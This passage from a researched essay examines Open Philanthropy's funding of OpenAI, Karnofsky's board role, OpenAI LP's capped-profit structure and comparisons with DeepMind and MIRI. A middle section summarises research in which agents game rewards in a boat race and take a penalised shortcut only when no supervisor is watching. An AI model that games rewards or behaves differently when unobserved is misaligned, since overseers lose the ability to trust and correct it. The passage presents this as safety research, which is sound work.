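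On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and admitted that they had let the prospect of making money influence them. Musk replied nine minutes later, ending the talks and saying he would not fund OpenAI again until the others had firmly committed to stay.

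The four negotiators were also four of the nonprofit's five directors. They copied Musk's chief of staff and Zilis into the exchange on 20 September, but not Karnofsky.

### The possible $100 million

Two days after the talks ended, Zilis spoke to Altman and wrote Musk a summary. By her account, Altman said Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had "potentially offered" a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but had not firmly committed. Altman "threw out" a figure of $100 million as the possible amount.

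This is a third-hand report of an offer nobody had committed to. Zilis did not say that Karnofsky had named the figure, which may have been Altman's guess. Altman also had a reason to be optimistic, because he had just told Musk that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and without this gift he saw a definite path only to tens of millions of dollars. Karnofsky could not have promised so much by himself, because the money would have had to come from Moskovitz and Tuna.

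A gift of that size would have been unusually large for Open Philanthropy. It would have been two and a half times what Open Philanthropy gave to all its work on AI risk in 2017, and more than OpenAI spent in 2017 and 2018 combined. It seems more likely that Karnofsky was annoyed and hinted at a smaller addition. He had recommended $30 million for a charity, and within six months its founders were dividing up the shares of a planned for-profit company.

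The $100 million never came. In 2018 and 2019 together, OpenAI's nonprofit received $83.5 million from all its donors.

Karnofsky may have complained before the talks failed. He lived with two of OpenAI's researchers, and Altman was bothered by how much Brockman and Sutskever told the staff about the negotiations. The hope of a large gift could have made Altman happier for OpenAI to remain a nonprofit, but it did much less to persuade Brockman and Sutskever. In his private notes from November, Brockman ranked a for-profit with suitable controls first, a nonprofit with lots of funding second, and leaving to do something of their own third. He thought OpenAI would need at most $150 million in 2018, but the founders expected to need $10 billion eventually. A gift of $100 million would have covered most of the first sum and 1% of the second, so it might have postponed a for-profit company but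 could hardly have removed the need for one.

Musk doesn't seem to have been impressed by the prospect either. In November Brockman wrote down Musk's complaint that he had ended up providing 70% of the cash, while "dustin", presumably Moskovitz, had donated but hadn't even shown up in person.

### Musk's demand for control

There is much better evidence that the talks failed because Musk wanted control. A week before they ended, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but added that this would change quickly. In August, Zilis had recorded the other founders' worries about his control, and they gave it as their main concern in the email that provoked him to end the talks. The negotiators, or someone they were confiding in, wrote all of this while they still hoped for a deal.

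In later accounts, OpenAI also says that Musk wanted a majority of the shares because he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that when the founders discussed who would succeed him, he talked about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI published these claims while fighting him in court, so they deserve less weight than the emails. Zilis, who has four children with Musk, testified in 2026 that the four founders had considered many ideas, some of them crazy, but had never all agreed on one. According to Local News Matters (2026), she also conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

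Musk had a different complaint, that he was giving the others free money to create a start-up and they might leave with it. In October, by OpenAI's account, he asked them to prove their commitment to the nonprofit by giving him two more seats on its board, promising not to quit for some time, and agreeing not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. Brockman and Sutskever never accepted.

If they had, Karnofsky might have become very powerful. On a board of seven, Musk would have had three votes, the other founders three, and Karnofsky one.

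Instead, Musk began arguing that OpenAI should join Tesla. In November the other founders privately considered removing him from the board. They had the three votes they needed without Karnofsky, but they decided against it, partly because Sutskever thought it would be morally wrong. In January 2018 Musk first supported and then rejected the coin offering. On 31 January he wrote that "the current board situation is very weak" and that OpenAI needed highly credible people to join, which did not reflect well on Karnofsky. Musk's resignation took effect on 21 February, according to a motion that OpenAI (2025) filed that October.

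### A company with capped returns

By late March 2018 four or five large companies were interested in investing in OpenAI, and Altman was considering a new idea, a deal in which they could earn up to 50 times their money if OpenAI built a profitable AGI. In April he told Zilis that the deal would involve an unusual kind of subsidiary and that most of the first round would probably come from Hoffman. He sent Musk the terms in August, and OpenAI formed the subsidiary, OpenAI LP, on 19 September.

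OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners contribute to it and share the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, twice the limit Altman had mentioned a year earlier. Anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

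For example, someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion before the cap, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. But if it came to $200 million, a great success for most start-ups, the investor would keep all of it, so the cap only made a difference if OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history.

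The nonprofit's board governed the partnership regardless of the size of the profits, and investors had to agree that the partnership's duty to OpenAI's Charter came before their returns. In the terms that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and said that the directors owed their duties only to the nonprofit. Birchall, however, called the partnership a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and thought it would be hard to argue that investors weren't very focused on their returns.

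OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to have a financial stake in the partnership, which meant at most three of the eight in March 2019. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts. If three directors had to abstain, Karnofsky would have one vote in five instead of one in eight.

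It is unclear how this rule applied to Karnofsky. His wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI, whose employees could receive stakes in the partnership, and he has since disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI through her. OpenAI's announcement covered directors who held stakes but did not mention their spouses. Nobody has made public when she received her stake or whether he abstained from any vote because of it.

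His vote on creating OpenAI LP isn't public either. OpenAI told the court in April 2025 that the board had approved the structure, but didn't say how each member voted. The Verge's list of trial exhibits, which goes up to 1 May 2026, mentions Karnofsky only in the summary of Zilis's message about the $100 million.

Karnofsky stayed on the board, so he presumably found the new arrangement acceptable, or at least thought he could do more good by staying than by resigning. The 2019 company was also quite different from the planned one that had reportedly annoyed him. The founders had intended to share that company among themselves, with Musk in charge at first, whereas OpenAI LP answered to the board Karnofsky sat on.

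He may have argued for some of these safeguards, but the first recorded versions came from other people. Sutskever said in the September 2017 call that he would prefer a new entity "beholden to the mission", and Altman described the cap to Zilis.

Karnofsky also had less to bargain with by then. In September 2017 OpenAI had just lost its largest donor, and the promise of more money from Open Philanthropy could have given him real influence. In December 2018, however, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively.

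### The end of Karnofsky's seat

On 29 December 2020, Kokotajlo (2020) shared the news of Amodei's departure in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. The New York Times, in an article quoted by Willison, cited three unnamed people as saying that Amodei and the colleagues who founded Anthropic with him had first asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out.

If that is right, the safety researchers asked the directors to use their strongest power while Karnofsky was one of them. His response is not publicly known. He may have supported the researchers and lost, thought they were wrong, or stood aside because one of them, Amodei, was his brother-in-law. In that last case, the family tie that had given Amodei easy access to a director would also have lost him that director's vote.

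Karnofsky left the board in 2021. He reportedly cited a potential conflict of interest, because his wife had helped launch Anthropic. The conflict was clear, since a director would learn OpenAI's plans while married to a founder of a competitor. He seems to have stayed on the board for at least a short time after Amodei's group left.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the 2018 report on misuse while at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. By then she worked at a research centre at Georgetown University. Some people have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her, which is plausible, but there is no public evidence that he did, or that Open Philanthropy had any right to fill the seat after its grant ended.

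Toner's testimony in 2026 illustrates how little a director can do without good information. She said that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, and that she was used to the board not being told about things. McCauley, who had served alongside Karnofsky, testified about growing doubts that the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the for-profit company, according to Piedmont Exedra. Both had voted to dismiss Altman and had reason to justify themselves. Their complaints also mostly concern the years after Karnofsky left. As a director, he planned to visit the office every week and knew several of the staff well, so he may have been better informed.

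By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six people, and four of them, including Toner, voted to remove Altman. Four was the smallest possible majority, so Toner could have prevented the dismissal by voting against it. When she resigned, Toner (2023) wrote that the directors had acted to protect their ability to supervise the company, not to slow its work.

The vote was legally enough, but employees and Microsoft held most of the power. Employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Altman was chief executive again by the following Tuesday. Fortune (2024) reported that of the four directors who had voted to remove him, Toner and two others left the board and D'Angelo stayed.

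### Christiano's appointment in 2026

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was also becoming a director of the for-profit company, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there. He votes on the board of the Foundation, which controls the company.

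| | Karnofsky, 2017 to 2021 | Christiano, from September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How he got the seat | Part of Open Philanthropy's grant | Appointed by the Foundation, with no donor mentioned |
| Main job at the time | Head of the funder | Adviser at a US government AI centre |
| Responsibility for safety | Shared with one other director | Seat on a formal committee |
| Announced recusals | None | In his government job, from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations |

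The Safety and Security Committee's position is much clearer than Karnofsky's was. Open Philanthropy did not announce what he and the other director could do if they were unhappy with OpenAI's safety work. The committee's powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's directors passed in September 2024, and OpenAI confirmed those powers in an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) when it restructured the company. The agreement keeps the committee inside the nonprofit and requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

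Christiano's recusal applies to his work advising the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. He will stay out of its evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. The recusal keeps his new position from influencing the government's tests but does not limit what he can do as a director.

Karnofsky's main conflicts of interest were inside OpenAI. The board sometimes handled directors' conflicts by having them recuse themselves. Zilis, who was a director from 2020 to 2023, testified that Altman and Brockman disclosed their stakes in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and did not vote on whether OpenAI should buy energy from it. But the directors let Zilis stay on the board after she told them that Musk was the father of her children.

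Christiano wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He had joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he said that joining did not mean he endorsed its safety practices. He also wanted the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders could verify.

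## Comparison cases: DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

If Open Philanthropy's grant determined which problems OpenAI's safety team worked on, a similar laboratory without the grant should have chosen different ones. DeepMind is the closest match. MIRI allows a different test, because Open Philanthropy also gave it a large grant in 2017, but MIRI's research had little in common with OpenAI's.

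### A safety team without the grant

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owned DeepMind and paid for its safety research. Open Philanthropy did not report any grant to DeepMind. Of the roughly $40 million that Karnofsky counted for AI risk in 2017, about $39 million went to OpenAI, MIRI and university researchers in Berkeley, Stanford and Montreal, leaving roughly $1 million for anything else. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, said in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that Open Philanthropy was neither funding nor directly involved in the collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind that produced the human preferences paper.

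Dewey mentioned that Open Philanthropy had technical advisors at DeepMind as well as at OpenAI, so DeepMind's researchers could hear its ideas without taking its money. He also named the two kinds of technical research that Open Philanthropy most wanted. One was reward learning, in which AI systems work out people's goals by interacting with them. The other was reliability, meaning that a system behaves well in situations unlike those it was trained in. DeepMind's safety team worked on both.

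### Boats and supervisors

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned eight safety problems into simple computer games. In each game, an agent moves one square at a time on a board of at most 10 by 10 squares. The agent sees a reward, while a hidden score measures what the researchers want. If the reward and the hidden score differ, the paper calls the game a specification problem, because the designer has left something out of the stated goal. In a robustness problem the two are the same, but something else makes the task hard to do well.

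In the boat race, the agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a track and earns three points whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction. But it can earn just as much by moving back and forth over one arrow. The hidden score counts only progress around the track. Leike and colleagues based this game on a fault in the video game CoastRunners that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI had described in 2016.

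Another game tests whether an agent behaves the same way when nobody is watching. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each step. The shortest route crosses a square where the agent loses 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is there half the time, and the agent can see when. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the shortcut earns 47 points without a supervisor and the long way round earns 41. A hidden score always includes the penalty, which reduces the shortcut to 17. Leike and colleagues compared this to diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

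The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each game. In the boat race, both learned to move back and forth instead of completing the course. In the other game, both took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm could pursue any goal other than the visible reward. They admitted that it could seem unfair to judge an agent by a score it never sees, but argued that designers of real systems will also leave things out of the reward. The results are therefore weak evidence of how hard the problems are to solve. The games were meant to test future methods, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used them again with agents based on language models.

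"AI Safety Gridworlds" had eight authors, all at DeepMind, at a time when OpenAI's safety team had about three people. The eight may not all have been full-time members of a safety team, but DeepMind evidently didn't need a grant from Open Philanthropy to have several researchers work on safety.

### Help for the person who judges

A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a research programme based on the method in the human preferences paper. The programme rests on the assumptions that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

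Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for results that are still too hard for a person to judge alone. In their example, an agent writes a fantasy novel, and the user would have to read the whole book to give a single piece of feedback. The developers therefore first train other agents on easier tasks, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. These agents help the user judge the novel, and the agent trained on those judgements can then help to judge something harder.

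Leike and colleagues didn't know whether small mistakes by the early agents would cause larger ones later. The helpers also have to check everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the story is original, for example, the author agent can copy an old one. The researchers hoped that another agent could point out such omissions.

Recursive reward modelling is very close to amplification, which OpenAI's safety team proposed the same year, and Leike and colleagues described it as a form of amplification. In amplification, an expert shows the system how to split up a question, while a user in recursive reward modelling only has to judge results, although they need to divide up the judging. Leike and colleagues thought that learning to copy experts' reasoning might not be economically competitive. They found OpenAI's first experiments with debate promising, but asked whether telling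 the truth would still be easier than lying when the facts were hard to check, and whether people could judge debaters much more persuasive than themselves.

### Where the problems matched

In September 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog, which Victoria Krakovna, one of the gridworld researchers, announced under the name Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. In its first post, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues divided technical AI safety into three areas:

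- **Specification** means making sure that a system's behaviour matches what its operator really intends. The boat race tests this.
- **Robustness** means keeping the system within safe limits when conditions change or someone tries to fool it. In one gridworld, the bridge over a lake of lava moved by a single square after training, and some agents ran straight at the lava.
- **Assurance** means being able to understand and control the system while it is in use.

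The gridworlds paper had named only the first two. Leike and colleagues had warned that passing a set of tests can't prove a system safe, and that researchers would also need ways to inspect it and to prove things about its behaviour. Others adopted the same three categories, including CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Helen Toner worked.

| Problem | OpenAI | DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
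| Learning goals from people | Human preferences paper, with DeepMind | The same paper, then the reward modelling programme |
| Judging work that is too hard for one person | Amplification and debate | Recursive reward modelling |
| Rewards with loopholes | CoastRunners | Boat race and other gridworlds |
| Switching agents off safely | A simple test in its Gym toolkit | A gridworld with an off switch |
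| Behaviour without a supervisor | Not a subject of its main safety papers | A gridworld |
| Proving that a network meets a specification | Not a subject of its main safety papers | Separate research on verification |
| Policy on misuse and competition | The 2018 misuse report and the Charter | Outside its technical programme |

The two laboratories overlapped most on learning from people and on judging difficult work, the main subjects of OpenAI's safety papers in 2017 and 2018. DeepMind chose these subjects without a grant from Open Philanthropy or Karnofsky on its board, so OpenAI could well have chosen them without either. DeepMind's broader interest in verification fits its other work, including an article on robust and verified AI. In it, DeepMind researchers compared a badly behaved network to a program with a bug, and looked for ways to check networks against a list of requirements,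 such as making predictions that obey the laws of physics.

The similarity between DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety agendas would be much stronger evidence that the grant did not steer OpenAI if the two teams had worked separately. But Leike and colleagues thanked Christiano, Irving and Amodei in the 2018 paper, and Christiano had commented on the gridworlds. If the grant had pushed OpenAI towards a new problem and DeepMind had then copied OpenAI, their agendas would still match. However, the ideas they shared were mostly older than the grant. Christiano had described amplification in October 2016, and several of the gridworld problems came from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Both teams most likely took their problems from the same small group of researchers, who had been talking to each other since before Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI.

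Policy is the only row in the table that fits Karnofsky's stated aims and has no counterpart in DeepMind's technical programme. But Clark was responsible for policy at OpenAI before the grant, and a list of technical papers would not include any policy work DeepMind did elsewhere.

### MIRI and the digits of pi

MIRI's main research programme, Agent Foundations, was about the mathematics of idealised agents and included few experiments on real AI systems. One of its subjects was how to reason about mathematical facts that nobody has had time to work out.

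Consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated it should presumably give the claim a probability of about 10%, because there are ten possible digits. But standard probability theory has a rule that if A implies B, then

P(A) ≤ P(B)

If the digit is a 7, that mathematical fact follows logically from any true statement in arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. The theory works for uncertainty about the outside world, such as the result of a coin toss, but does not allow uncertainty about mathematics.

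*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a partial solution that treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner might offer to buy or sell shares in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, for one distant digit of pi after another. A trader could sell a share each time, collecting 30 cents and paying out a dollar about once in ten sales, for an average profit of 20 cents per share. A good reasoner should not keep losing money this way.

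Garrabrant and colleagues required that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They found an algorithm that meets this requirement. If the digits are hard to predict, its price for a 7 eventually settles near 10 cents. The algorithm also learns to recognise patterns in mathematical statements long before it can prove them. But it uses computing power inefficiently and may take extremely long to reach good answers, and Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

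*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the method in *Logical Induction* the "crown jewel" of its field, but the method's use for AI safety is less clear. In the 2018 reward modelling paper, Leike and colleagues wrote that MIRI's mathematics might be necessary to check agents that design better versions of themselves. They also thought that even complete solutions to MIRI's research problems would need further work before anyone could use them to align a real system.

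### Half a budget for research the funder doubted

Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI in 2016, with a $500,000 grant. Judging by its short public account of the OpenAI grant, it examined MIRI more thoroughly than it did OpenAI. Four technical advisors, Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, reviewed most of the five recent pieces of work that MIRI chose. Open Philanthropy also paid seven computer science professors and a graduate student for reviews. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the staff and advisors then spent a whole day discussing it.

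Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI's work was roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisors agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to matter most in a similar scenario. It also worried that MIRI had little practical experience of machine learning and that its undiplomatic style had put mainstream researchers off the subject.

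Open Philanthropy gave the money anyway because it thought its advisors might be wrong. MIRI had worked on these risks for years when hardly anyone else did, so few people were qualified to judge it. Christiano, who had thought about the subject the longest of the four, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also wanted some researchers to study how ordinary approaches could fail, and it credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem early. It could see a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount partly for how well it thought the sum would signal its attitude. That choice supports Ben Hoffman's argument that people would read a grant as an endorsement.

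In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it had promised OpenAI. The main reason, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, was a very positive review of logical induction by a respected machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy's first review of MIRI had included this result, but no outside expert had assessed it because it was unpublished and MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research as a whole, but now thought it had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

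The grant was small next to OpenAI's but very large for MIRI. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and that Open Philanthropy had made the increase conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. One instalment to OpenAI was only 30% of what OpenAI received in 2017. So Open Philanthropy probably had more financial power over MIRI, whose research it doubted, than over OpenAI.

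Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have used its funding to change what MIRI studied. In 2016 it suggested that MIRI might earn a renewal with good results from a newer machine learning programme, which MIRI had announced before the first grant. Instead, MIRI won the larger grant that followed mainly through a mathematical result of the kind Open Philanthropy had doubted. Open Philanthropy then recommended $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, bringing its general support for MIRI since 2016 to about $14.6 million. It appears to have selected which work to fund, giving larger grants where it had more confidence. If it could pay half of MIRI's budget without changing MIRI's research agenda, the fact that it paid a smaller share of OpenAI's budget is weak evidence that it changed OpenAI's agenda.

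Open Philanthropy also funded university research on particular topics. In August 2016 it gave $5.6 million over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. In 2017 it gave $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, $1.6 million of it for Yoshua Bengio's group, and $1.45 million to Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley to study robots with badly specified goals. Percy Liang at Stanford received $1.34 million over four years for work on subjects such as AI systems that recognise what they don't know. These four grants came to about $10.7 million. Open Philanthropy still left the researchers a good deal of freedom. It disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most, but chose to keep discussing them instead of fixing an agenda, with a detailed review about every six months. For about $330,000 a year it got a fifth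 of Liang's research time and roughly three graduate students. One year's payment to OpenAI would have funded about 30 groups like that, if there had been enough suitable professors.

### Few organisations and many shared people

OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the 2017 grant. DeepMind had a rich owner, and MIRI did not build advanced AI systems. Either difference could have affected which problems researchers chose, regardless of what Open Philanthropy did.

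The same people also worked across all three. Christiano had ties to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and DeepMind, and had also collaborated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked for mostly recent work in its 2016 review, partly to avoid judging papers he had helped write. Max Harms and others at MIRI helped DeepMind design the game with the absent supervisor. David Krueger worked on the reward modelling paper as an intern at DeepMind. He came from the Montreal institute that Open Philanthropy funded, although it's unclear whether any of that money funded his work.

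With so much contact, the comparison could reveal only a large effect, such as OpenAI abandoning its earlier problems for ones that only its funder cared about. It can't rule out that the grant let OpenAI hire one more safety researcher or publish a paper several months sooner. It is even less useful for judging Karnofsky's influence as a director, because he did not sit on DeepMind's board and Open Philanthropy mentions no seat for him on MIRI's board in its accounts of the MIRI grants.
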